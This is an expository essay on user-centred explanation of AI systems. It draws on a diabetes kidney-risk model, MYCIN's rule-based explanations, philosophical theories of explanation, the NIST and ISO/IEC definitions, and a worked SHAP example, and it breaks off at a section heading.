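# User-centred explanation of AI systems: comprehensibility, context and provenance

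## What it means to explain an AI system to someone

An explanation of an AI system is an account, meant for a particular person, of how the system works or why it produced a particular result. The user of an explanation is the person who receives it and has to understand, judge or act on it. This may be an engineer who built the system, a doctor who consults it, or a patient whose treatment depends on it. An explanation can be correct and still not help its user. Few patients, for example, would be helped by a printout of the equations behind their diagnosis. Designers of user-centred explanations first work out what a particular kind of user needs to understand or do, and then test the explanation against that need.

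In *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), a group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM Research, called for explanations that are "user-comprehensible, context-aware, and provenance-enabled". This means that an explanation should be understandable to the user, suit the user's situation, and include a record of where its contents came from.

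### One score, several questions

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical procedure that turns facts about a case, called input features, into an output, usually a category or a number. Molnar's *Terminology* uses "target" for the information the machine learns to predict and "prediction" for the model's estimate of it.

Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023), in *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, built a medical model of this kind. On the day a person is first diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, the model estimates their risk of developing chronic kidney disease within a year. This disease is a lasting loss of kidney function that often follows type 2 diabetes. The model uses the person's age group, sex and earlier diagnoses, which are recorded as standard codes from insurance claims. It gives the risk as a percentage, and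 one screen of the group's prototype shows 66.35% with the label "High Risk".

That percentage comes from a model trained on the records of past patients whose outcomes were known. A training program adjusted the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fitted those outcomes as well as possible. The group tried several kinds of model. The simplest, logistic regression, gives each feature one weight and adds up the results, so a careful reader can see which features raise the score. The group chose a neural network, which passes the features through layers of arithmetic, each recombining the results of the one before. An engineer can print every weight in such a network and still not see why this patient scored 66.35%, which is why people call these models black boxes. Model transparency is the degree to which a person can inspect and follow how a model computes its outputs,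 and a neural network has little of it.

One response is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for a model's output after the fact, without changing the model. For the kidney score, Chari and colleagues used SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The doctor sees a list of factors, perhaps including high blood pressure, each with the size of its influence on the score. A large number beside high blood pressure means that it strongly influenced the score, but does not establish that treating it would protect this patient's kidneys.

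Different people want different explanations of the same output. In an example from Chari and colleagues, a physician asking about a treatment recommendation wants the biology, the patient wants the basics, and a hospital administrator wants to know about possible bias. The same would apply if all three asked about the kidney score of 66.35%.

The doctor has to make a treatment decision. The 2023 group's sample questions for clinicians include which of the patient's other conditions might affect the decision, why the risk matters, and what the patient's A1C (a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months) was at the time of the prediction. The list of factors cannot answer the last question. The model's features did not include laboratory values, so no attribution method can provide one. Designers have to build the system to retrieve the A1C result from the patient's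 file.

The patient may not know what chronic kidney disease is, or may take a high score to mean that the disease has already begun. A few sentences on the condition, what the percentage means and what the patient can do would help. The percentage can be read as the probability of developing the disease only if roughly two thirds of the people who receive such a score go on to develop it. Statisticians call this property calibration, and neural networks often lack it.

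The administrator wants to know whether the scores are systematically too high or too low for some groups of patients. One patient's attributions cannot show this. It would help to know that the developers drew their data from commercially insured people who were between 19 and 64 at their first diabetes diagnosis. A hospital whose diabetic patients are mostly in their seventies has good reason to hesitate to rely on the scores.

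### Explanation when programs ran on rules

The demand for explanations is much older than neural networks of this sort. MYCIN, a program from Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on serious infections and the drugs to treat them. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules, which its builders had obtained from experts. Each rule had a number for the strength of its conclusion. The program worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could settle the identity, then for the facts those rules required, and it asked the doctor when it needed a fact.

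Every question therefore came from a rule, and the first explanations did little more than display that rule. According to the project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP, to help with debugging. The team then noticed that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis developed the command into two, WHY and HOW.

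*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977, shows how MYCIN responds to the commands WHY and HOW. MYCIN has just asked whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program displays its current goal, which is to find the organism's category, and three facts it has already established: the organism's reaction to a laboratory stain, its rod shape and its ability to live with or without oxygen. It then displays the rule: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria, a family that includes many gut bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up one goal and explains that the category helps to determine the organism's identity. HOW moves down instead, to the grounds for a fact. For the stain, the program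 shows that the doctor supplied the result earlier, in answer to question 11.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output. These explanations were faithful to a degree that later ones struggled to match, because the text on the screen was a translation of the rule the program was applying.

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe had 146 physicians rate fifteen possible demands on a computer consultant, on a scale from −2 to +2. The physicians rated the ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis second lowest, at −0.45. More than half of them had signed up for a course on medical computing, which could have biased the answers, though the ratings of these demands did not show the subgroup differences found elsewhere in the survey. The ratings reflect what physicians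 say they want from a system, which may not be what improves their decisions.

MYCIN's weakness became clear when William Clancey tried to use its rules to teach medical students. One rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. Clancey pointed out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) that the rule omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could display the rule but could not explain to a student why it held. The order of conditions inside a rule also hid knowledge. *NEOMYCIN*, by Clancey and Letsinger, describes a meningitis rule that checks whether the patient is at least 17 before it checks for alcoholism. The first check keeps the program from asking whether a small child drinks, a reason that is obvious to a human reader but was not recorded in the program.

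NEOMYCIN, the successor that Clancey and Letsinger introduced in 1981, held its diagnostic strategy in separate, general rules, so it could explain that strategy as well. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) gives an example. Suppose the program asks whether a patient is taking any medication. An older explanation would mention only that the program needs to find out about penicillin. A strategic explanation adds the principle that general questions come before specific ones where possible, which a student can apply to later cases.

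### Early attempts to fit the answer to the user

The explanations described so far were the same for every user. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype in 1982 that adapted them to the user's expertise, which the user entered as a level from 1 to 10. The system's builders had scored each concept in a chain of causes for complexity. The program mentioned only concepts that scored between the user's level and a point slightly above it, plus any the builders had marked as especially important. One example explained how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. A user at level 3 read that the gland raises the calcium in the blood and that the calcium causes the stones. If the user asked for more detail, the program added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. A user at level 7 could also ask about the bone breakdown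 and read about the cells and the messenger molecule responsible.

The scheme is ingenious, but it adjusts only the amount of detail. The administrator in the kidney case would get a longer or shorter account of the biology but nothing about bias. The MYCIN team ran into the same difficulty with users' questions. They report that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what patient information was already available and what had come up earlier in the session.

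In the 2000s, CALO, a large project funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, set out to build a software assistant for office work. *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn*, by McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, describes the assistant's explanation component using the example of a laptop purchase, in which the assistant collects three quotes, obtains approval and sends the order. A user could interrupt to ask why it was doing a step, when it would finish or which sources it had used. The component chose how to answer based on the state of the task, past interactions and a model of the user, and it suggested follow-up questions. In 2007 the user model still covered only preferences.

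### The turn to the inside of models, and back

Rules take a lot of work, because people have to write them and update them as knowledge changes. Machine learning removed much of that work but also the readable rules, so researchers had to find out what their own models were doing, a problem MYCIN's builders never had. DARPA launched a research programme on explainable AI that concentrated largely on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Chari and colleagues grant that looking inside the black box can be useful, but argue that this alone does not give people explanations that suit them. Other researchers had already called for the field to start again from the user, in a series of reviews and position papers in the late 2010s.

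Their own proposal relies on three tools for organising knowledge. Provenance is a record of where data, knowledge or a conclusion came from, what steps produced it, and who was responsible. If a screen shows treatment advice beside the kidney score, the advice's provenance would include the guideline, the edition, and the program that picked out the passage. An ontology is a machine-readable vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them; a medical one might classify high blood pressure as a disease of the circulatory system. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, for instance from a drug to the protein it acts on and from the protein to a disease. With these tools, a program can follow a chain of links and show the user each step, along with the provenance of each link if someone has recorded it.

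Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, now write many explanations in reply to whatever the user types. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that researchers still mostly study explanations as fixed objects, such as charts and summary panels, while people increasingly get them in conversation. Their example is a score for the risk that a patient will have to return to hospital. A chart shows "prior admissions = +0.78", whereas a conversational system can put this in a sentence, that past hospital visits weighed most heavily in the prediction, and the patient can ask what that means.

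Conversation removes some old obstacles, such as having to learn commands or choose a number from 1 to 10, but it does not guarantee a suitable answer. In one of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, a 72-year-old woman asks her health app to explain a concern it raised. The app replies with accurate figures: a fatigue count, an average blood pressure of 142/91 and a medication score of 61%. She reads the reply twice, puts the phone down and never raises the matter with her doctor. Mathur and Desai wrote the scenarios as composites to provoke discussion, so they show how such an exchange can go wrong but not how often it does.

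In another of their scenarios, a man asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It reminds him that he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. The reply satisfies him, but he cannot tell whether those preferences shaped the recommendation or whether the system put the reasons together afterwards. The reply is plausible, meaning that it seems convincing to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. An explanation of the kidney score could have the same problem. A language model with no access to the attributions could write a smooth paragraph about the patient's blood pressure, and it would seem just as convincing if blood pressure had contributed nothing to the 66.35%.

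## Competing definitions of explanation

Philosophers have argued over the definition of explanation since the 1940s, mostly with examples from physics and everyday life, and AI researchers and standards bodies have since written their own definitions. They disagree about what an explanation is about, what makes one correct, and whether the definition should include the person who receives it. Depending on the definition, a smooth but false paragraph about blood pressure might be a bad explanation of the kidney score or no explanation at all.

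### Deduction from true premises

The modern debate begins with Carl Hempel, who published the deductive-nomological model with Paul Oppenheim in 1948 ("nomological" means, roughly, lawful). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the model divides an explanation into a sentence describing what is to be explained and the sentences offered to account for it. The description must follow logically from the other sentences, which must all be true and include at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. For example, an astronomer can explain the position of Mars at a given time by deriving it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their positions and velocities at an earlier time.

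The condition about laws excludes coincidences. In Hempel's example, every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald, but a seat on the board does not explain anyone's baldness. The law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure, however, does explain why a particular gas expanded. Hempel never managed to state what separates laws from coincidences, and no later account has won general acceptance.

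The model fits the kidney network surprisingly well. A printout of the patient's features, the network's weights and every arithmetic step contains only true statements, and the score of 66.35% follows from them. It is less clear whether the printout contains a law. The rule inside a trained network has no exceptions, but it holds for only one piece of software, and philosophers disagree about whether generalisations of narrow scope count as laws even in biology and economics. If the printout qualifies as an explanation, it explains why the network produced the score, but not why the patient is at risk, which would require laws about kidneys.

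When laws make an event only probable, Hempel required the premises of an explanation to give the event a high probability. Taking penicillin therefore explains why a patient recovered from a streptococcus infection if most people who take it recover, but not if fewer than half do. By the same standard, a risk score of 20% could not explain why a patient later developed kidney disease.

The best-known objection to Hempel's account concerns a flagpole. Given the sun's position, one can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow. Both derivations meet Hempel's conditions, but only the first seems to be an explanation. Similarly, someone with the kidney score and all the other inputs could sometimes work out whether the patient's record contains high blood pressure, but the score does not explain the blood pressure.

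Hempel accepted that an explanation may make sense to a physicist and baffle everyone else. He thought this was a fact about the audience and had no bearing on whether the explanation was correct.

### Answers to someone's question

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, rather than a relation between a theory and a fact, as this tradition had assumed. Context settles what the question means. The question has a topic (the fact the asker wants explained), a contrast class (the alternatives the asker has in mind) and a relevance relation (which determines what sort of information counts as an answer). The answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the topic, X is the contrast class and A is relevant in the required way.

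Van Fraassen's example is "Why is this conductor warped?" The asker may want to know why this conductor is warped and another is straight, or why it is warped now when it was straight before. The asker may also want to know the cause of the warping or, if the shape has a function in a power station, its purpose. "Why 66.35%?" is just as ambiguous. A doctor might mean "Why does this patient score so much higher than the last one?" and might want to know either which information in the record raised the score or what is endangering the patient's kidneys.

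This theory still requires the topic and the answer to be true, and the other members of the contrast class to be false. The answer must also favour the topic, meaning that it raises the topic's probability relative to the alternatives, and it must compare well with rival answers.

Theories like this are called pragmatic because they must refer to the people involved or their situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* name Peter Achinstein's 1983 theory as another influential one. Achinstein starts from the act of explaining, in which a speaker answers a question intending to make the matter understandable to someone. The explanation is correct if the answer is correct, but whether it is a good one to give depends on what the audience already knows and wants to know.

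Tim Miller's 2019 review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought research on how people explain things to each other into AI. Miller found that everyday explanations are contrastive, since people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they do not mention the alternative. They are selective, since the explainer picks one or two causes from many. They are also social, in that the explainer adapts them to what the listener seems to believe. Miller adds that people find causes more useful than probabilities, which is a problem for a tool whose main output is a percentage. These findings describe how people explain things, and a false explanation can also be contrastive, selective and social.

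Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that AI researchers often confuse contrastive and counterfactual explanations, calling both "contrastive". The answer to a contrastive question, such as "Why was the score high rather than low?", is a fact. A counterfactual question, such as "What would have had to be different for the score to be low?", calls for a hypothesis about a case that did not occur.

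The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes a view in cognitive science that an explanation is a kind of mental representation. If that is right, the doctor has an explanation only after making sense of the list of factors on the screen.

### Understanding without strict truth

Páez's main proposal is that AI researchers should stop seeking explanations in the philosophers' sense and aim for understanding instead. In Hempel's tradition, both the thing explained and the statements that explain it must be true. Otherwise the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston would count as an explanation. Páez argues that explanations of opaque models cannot meet this condition. Even someone who examines all the weights and the training data cannot trace a particular output back to its causes, and developers deliberately introduce randomness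 into training.

This overstates the case. Randomness in training affects which network the developers end up with, but once trained, a network like the kidney model normally does the same arithmetic on the same inputs every time, and a program can record each step. A true account therefore exists, but no person could follow it, which is still a good reason to look for another kind of explanation.

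Many of the philosophers Páez draws on hold that understanding is compatible with some falsehood. The more cautious require only the central claims to be true. Catherine Elgin goes further and calls useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods", which need only be "true enough" for the purpose. Páez gives the example of a subway map, which distorts distances and tunnel routes but must show the right lines, stations and intersections to be useful. Similarly, an engineer can use Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, to work out why a bridge collapsed.

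Duncan Pritchard's example of a house fire supports the view that understanding requires true beliefs. Someone who believes that vandals burned down the house, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burned down. Páez replies that truth is required only in simple cases like this one, where an investigator can analyse all the relevant causes, and not where people need models and idealisations.

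Both intuitions apply to explanations of the kidney score. An explanation that attributes the score to blood pressure when it played no part is like the story about the vandals, while one that names the three largest contributions and omits dozens of small ones is more like the subway map.

According to Páez, a simplified stand-in for a model should be "as faithful to the original model as possible", come with a warning about where it breaks down, and be comprehensible to its intended user. The user also needs to do more than repeat a true sentence. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth knows why it is warming, but may have no idea what would happen if all human activity stopped or a volcano the size of Krakatoa erupted. Páez takes the ability to answer such what-if questions as a sign of understanding. Similarly, a doctor may be able to report that heart disease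 raised the score, but not whether the score would be much lower without it.

### Definitions written for AI systems

AI researchers mostly adopted the pragmatic theories' view that an explanation depends on its audience, but they less consistently required explanations to be true. In their 2018 survey *Explaining Explanations*, Leilani Gilpin and colleagues judge an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness. Interpretability is how well people can understand the explanation, which depends on what they already know. Completeness is how accurately it describes the system's operation. The two conflict because the most accurate description of a network is its mathematics, which few people can read.

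In a widely cited 2020 survey, Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues begin their definition with "given an audience" and count an AI system as explainable if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. The phrasing comes from the Cambridge dictionary. The United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the ICO, relies on the same dictionary entry in its guidance *What goes into an explanation?* and infers that explanations should differ between people. The entry does not mention truth, presumably because people take it for granted in ordinary conversation.

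Ilaria Tiddi and colleagues wanted a definition that a computer could store and search, so in 2015 they proposed treating an explanation as a quadruple: an antecedent, an outcome, a theory that links them, and the situation in which they occur. For the kidney score, the antecedent might be a diagnosis of heart disease, the outcome the score of 66.35%, and the situation a new diagnosis of diabetes. The theory could be the network's weights or the physiology of the kidney, which give quite different explanations. The definition allows either theory but doesn't provide a way to choose between them, and it doesn't include the reader of the explanation.

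*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". Its first principle requires only that a system supply an explanation, which the report says may be incorrect, uninformative or unintelligible. Two other principles cover quality. The Meaningful principle requires the intended recipient to understand the explanation, and the Explanation Accuracy principle requires it to reflect correctly how the system reached its output. Neither principle requires the output to be right, so a system can give an accurate explanation of a wrong diagnosis.

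The fourth principle, Knowledge Limits, requires a system to recognise cases it was not designed for. A program that classifies birds should not name a species when a user uploads a picture of an apple. Likewise, the kidney model should warn the doctor when a patient was first diagnosed with diabetes at 75, well outside the age range of its training data.

In September 2025, the two main international standards bodies agreed to define an explanation as the result of expressing a rationale or a justification "in a way that humans can understand" (ISO/IEC, 2025). A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not that information affected it. Suppose a neural network labels a patient as high risk, and a medical guideline would do the same because of conditions the network ignored. The guideline's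 reasoning would justify the label, so a program could present it as an explanation under the standard. A doctor would easily mistake it for a report of what the network did, unless the screen made the difference clear.

The standard also allows explanations for end users to favour comprehension, and factors the users can control, over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. For example, an explanation for a patient might mention blood pressure, which treatment can lower, but leave out age.

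### Chari and colleagues' definition, clause by clause

Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, repeat the definition from their *Foundations* chapter with slightly different wording. In both versions, an explanation is first of all "an account of the system, its workings". Elsewhere in *Foundations*, they distinguish transparency (general information about a system and its training data) from explainability (how a specific result came about). Their definition of explanation covers both, so an answer to the hospital administrator's question about the training data would count as an explanation.

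The two definitions also differ in how they treat knowledge. *Foundations* says the account covers "the implicit and explicit knowledge used in its reasoning processes" and, separately, the specific decision. *Directions* says it covers the knowledge that the system uses "to arrive at conclusions in general and the specific decision at hand". This second version seems to require a description of the knowledge behind the decision, but less clearly a description of the decision itself. Chari and colleagues do not comment on the change, and probably meant the same thing both times. They also do not define "implicit", which could refer to what a network has learned and stored in its weights, or to unstated reasons like the one behind MYCIN's check on a patient's age.

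The definition makes more sense as a list of things an explanation may be about, since the same chapter lists nine types of explanation, each of which answers a different kind of question. If the "and" in the definition is taken literally, an explanation has to cover the system, its workings, its knowledge and the decision all at once, and hardly any would qualify. A doctor who asks for the patient's A1C at the time of the prediction, for example, wants one number and a date.

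The last clause requires the account to be "sensitive to the end-user's understanding, context, and current needs". Only this clause separates an explanation from technical documentation, and it is also the vaguest. If a program asks for the user's level of expertise and then gives an answer that is far too advanced, it is unclear whether it has met the requirement. Chari and colleagues concede that some of the qualities they want may be hard to measure while a system is running, and suggest user surveys and interactive methods.

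This definition omits provenance, which appears instead in their separate definition of explainable knowledge-enabled systems, the systems meant to produce such explanations.

Neither version explicitly requires faithfulness. The requirement is arguably implicit, since an account of workings that the system does not have is not an account of "its workings". The surrounding discussion lends this reading some support by calling for trustworthy and transparent accounts. But Chari and colleagues use "counterfactual faithfulness", a term borrowed from earlier work, to ask for causal information from experts or the literature of the field. A sound medical paragraph on how high blood pressure damages the kidneys would meet that request even if the network had not used blood pressure.

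### Four test cases

Four possible responses to questions about the kidney score show where the definitions differ. The first is the complete printout of the network's arithmetic, which nobody can read. The second is the false paragraph about blood pressure, which satisfies the doctor. The third is a useful approximation, a rule of thumb that matches the network's "High Risk" label for nine out of ten patients with a certain set of diagnoses. The fourth is an accurate list of the factors behind one patient's score, given to the administrator, who asked whether the scores run too high for some groups.

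| Definition | Unreadable complete trace | Satisfying false story | Useful approximation | True answer to the wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel | Passes, if the network's rule counts as a law | Fails | Passes as a true statistical claim | Passes |
| Van Fraassen | Passes, if the question was about the arithmetic | Fails | Passes, if presented as approximate | Fails |
| Achinstein | Correct, not good | Incorrect | Can be good | Not good |
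| Miller | Fails, not selective | Can have all three features | Passes | Fails |
| Páez (understanding) | Fails | Fails | Passes, with its limits | Fails for this user |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Complete, not interpretable | Interpretable, not complete | Partly both | Passes |
| Arrieta and colleagues | Fails | Not explicitly excluded | Passes | Not explicitly excluded |
| Tiddi and colleagues | Passes | Has the right form | Passes | Passes |
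| Phillips and colleagues, first principle only | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Phillips and colleagues, all principles | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| ISO/IEC | Fails | Fails as a rationale, might pass as a justification | Passes | Passes |
| Chari and colleagues | Fails | Not explicitly excluded | Passes | Fails |

Some of these verdicts are debatable, especially those on the false story. A defender of Arrieta and colleagues could argue that false details only seem to make a system's functioning clear. That is a fair reading of their definition, but a developer who tests a system by asking users whether the explanation was clear would never discover that it was false. It is safer for the definition to state that an explanation must be true.

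Approximation is less of a problem than the disagreement between Hempel and Páez suggests, because a simplification can often be made true by stating how approximate it is. For example, the false claim that the network labels every patient with these diagnoses as high risk can be replaced with the true claim that it labels nine in ten of them as high risk. The second claim makes the label highly probable, which is what Hempel required of statistical explanations. Páez's demand that a simplified model come with a statement of its limits is much the same. This doesn't work in every case, since some simplifications, such as the distortions of a subway map, can't be expressed as a percentage.

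A definition can exclude a true answer to the wrong question only if it refers to the question or to the user's needs. NIST's Meaningful principle does, because Phillips and colleagues include relevance to the query in it. Together, their principles give the most sensible results of any row in the table because they list the requirements separately. However, Phillips and colleagues do not settle what to do when those requirements conflict. They observe that a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to some audiences, while a short one may be easy to follow but incomplete, so they leave the measure of accuracy flexible.

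### Does an audience cost objectivity?

Many philosophers distrust definitions of explanation that mention the audience. If an explanation is whatever answers someone's question in a way that person accepts, then astrology can provide explanations. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made this objection to van Fraassen in 1987. They argued that his theory does not limit the relevance relation, so one could invent a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars. Van Fraassen can answer that current science rules out astral influence, but then a scientific explanation is simply one that current science approves. That definition cannot settle cases where scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something. Páez, who wants AI researchers to attend to users, also holds that van Fraassen's and Achinstein's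 theories lack objectivity.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, Kim (2018) asks why we shouldn't give cancer doctors a hypnotising explanation if the goal is to make more of them trust an AI system's diagnoses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that traditional theories can easily accept that people's interests determine what they want explained. A doctor may ask about one patient and an administrator about whole groups, but the truth of the answer to either question does not depend on what the person asking would like to hear. Objectivity is lost only if the audience also decides what counts as a correct answer. People's judgements about what explains what are not arbitrary either. In an experiment by Lien and Cheng that the encyclopedia reports, people preferred to describe a cause C of an effect E at the level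 that maximised Pr(E | C) − Pr(E | not-C), the difference that the cause makes to the effect's probability. Objective theories try to capture this kind of pattern.

The usual reply to the objection distinguishes a correct explanation from a good one. Kim gives the example of a kindergartner who asks a medical researcher why his brother has Down's syndrome and receives the latest scientific paper on chromosome 21. The paper is a correct explanation even though the boy cannot understand it, but it is not a good one for him. Conversely, a picture of humans descending from apes may help a small child grasp evolution, although strictly speaking humans and apes descend from a common ancestor.

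The separation does not settle everything, because the picture of the apes is a good explanation that is not quite correct, and the makers of the hypnotising explanation might claim the same of theirs. Kim therefore adds the test that an explanation is good to the extent that its audience can answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The explanation's content must be "reasonably accurate", and the audience must not be answering by luck, which one can check by varying the questions.

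In one of Kim's examples, a system explains that it classified a bird as a cardinal because the bird lacks the black wings of a scarlet tanager, which otherwise looks similar. The tester asks what would be true if the bird had black wings, and offers three options: it would be more likely to be a cardinal, less likely to be a cardinal, or more likely to be a scarlet tanager. Kim gives the second as the right answer, but the third seems equally right, so even a simple test takes some care to write.

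"Reasonably accurate" is vague, and Kim leaves it to regulators to set a minimum score on the test for each field. The what-if questions partly make up for this vagueness because they can expose a false explanation. A doctor who believed the false paragraph would expect the kidney score to fall if high blood pressure were deleted from the patient's record. The network would still return 66.35% for the altered record, so the doctor would fail the test. The tester must be able to run the network to mark that answer wrong, because questioning the doctor alone would not reveal the mistake.

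## What technical accounts of transparency explain and leave out

Anyone marking the doctor's answers has to know what the network would output if a record were changed. Technical accounts of transparency are meant to provide that knowledge. Some developers keep a model simple enough to follow, and others analyse a complicated model after training it.

### Three notions of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what this meant. Lipton divided transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

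A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters to its prediction in a reasonable time. (Other researchers use "simulatability" for a test of how well people can predict a model's output after seeing an explanation.) A model's size matters more than its type. A score based on five yes-or-no questions easily meets this definition, while a linear model with ten thousand weights does not, and Lipton points out that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep decision tree. Simulatability also depends on whether one counts the whole model or only the part that handles a single case. Nobody could keep all of MYCIN's rules in mind, but the chain of rules behind one question was short.

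Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, one branch of a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The weights in a logistic regression can mislead, even though they seem intuitive because each applies to a single input. In Lipton's example, a model may link flu vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

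Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single best solution, even for data nobody has seen yet, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. The term's meaning has since shifted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares many interpretable models, sorts them by Lipton's three notions but takes algorithmic transparency to mean that people can inspect the mathematical steps from input to output. A neural network can be transparent in this sense even if nobody understands how its training works.

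Chari and colleagues distinguish transparency, or general information about a system, from explainability, which includes justifying a specific result. Their distinction doesn't match Lipton's. A one-page description of the patients in the kidney model's training data counts as transparency for Chari and colleagues, although it doesn't help anyone follow a calculation. A published list of weights may make the model transparent in Lipton's sense without revealing who the patients were. A doctor who follows every step to a score still has no justification for it, because a model can reach a medically absurd result by clear arithmetic.

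### How SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs

The kidney network is too large to work through and its weights have no obvious meaning, so its developers turned to SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced this method. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's prediction and the model's average prediction.

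Take an invented model that estimates risk from two features, age and hypertension (high blood pressure). If we know neither fact about a patient, our best guess at the model's output is its average, 10%. If we learn only that the patient has hypertension, the guess rises to 18%. If we learn only the patient's age, it rises to 14%. With both facts, the model gives 30%. How much each fact adds depends on which one we learn first:

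| Order | Added by hypertension | Added by age |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, then age | 18 − 10 = 8 | 30 − 18 = 12 |
| Age, then hypertension | 30 − 14 = 16 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 12 | 8 |

SHAP takes the average, so hypertension gets 12 percentage points and age gets 8. Added to the starting value of 10%, these give the prediction of 30%.

For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature i is

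φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

In this formula, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. S contains s features, and v(S) is the expected prediction when we know only those features. The factorial k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! equals 1. The second bracket is how much feature i changes the expected prediction once we know S. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, that share is always one half, so hypertension gets ½ × 8 + ½ × 16 = 12.

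Lundberg and Lee justify the formula with three properties. Local accuracy means that the contributions and the starting value add up to the prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its credit does not fall. Among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three.

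The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, and twenty features already give more than a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Most models cannot accept a blank input, so the software also needs a way to represent "unknown" features. A common shortcut is to fill them in from other patients' records as if the features were unrelated. This can create patients who are very unlikely to exist, such as a 20-year-old with the diagnoses of an 80-year-old.

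The alternative is to average only over patients who share the known facts, but then a feature can get credit even if the model does not use it. Suppose the model does not use hypertension but does use heart disease, which is more common in people with hypertension. Learning that a patient has hypertension raises the estimated chance of heart disease, and therefore the expected output, so SHAP would give hypertension some credit. A doctor cannot tell from the finished list which method the software used.

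### What the doctor still does not know

The figures 12 and 8 don't show how the two features combine. Separately, hypertension adds 8 points and age adds 4, which accounts for 12 of the 20 points between the average and this patient. The other 8 points appear only when both facts are known, and SHAP splits them equally between the two features. A doctor might well want to know that hypertension counts for much more at this patient's age, but the list doesn't show it.

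It also does not show what the model would predict for the same patient without hypertension. The 14% for age alone is an average over people of that age with and without hypertension. If a quarter of them have it, the model must predict about 8.7% for the others, since a quarter of 30 plus three quarters of 8.7 is roughly 14. The true difference would then be about 21 points, so subtracting 12 from 30 to get 18% would give too high an answer. Kim and Páez use what-if questions of this kind to find out whether someone has understood.

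Whether treating the hypertension would protect the patient depends on the patient's body, and the model may be badly wrong about that. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. An accurate attribution would have shown that asthma lowered the model's score, but using that attribution to decide who needs care would have been dangerous.

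SHAP also explains a score relative to a baseline chosen in advance, in this case why the patient scored 30% rather than the average of 10%. A doctor who wants to know why this patient scored 30% when the last one scored 18% needs a different calculation. Other questions from the kidney project, such as why the risk matters and which of the patient's other conditions should affect the decision, need medical knowledge that the attributions do not contain. SHAP breaks down a wrong score in the same way as a right one, so the list gives the doctor no reason to believe the 30%.

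### Simple stand-ins

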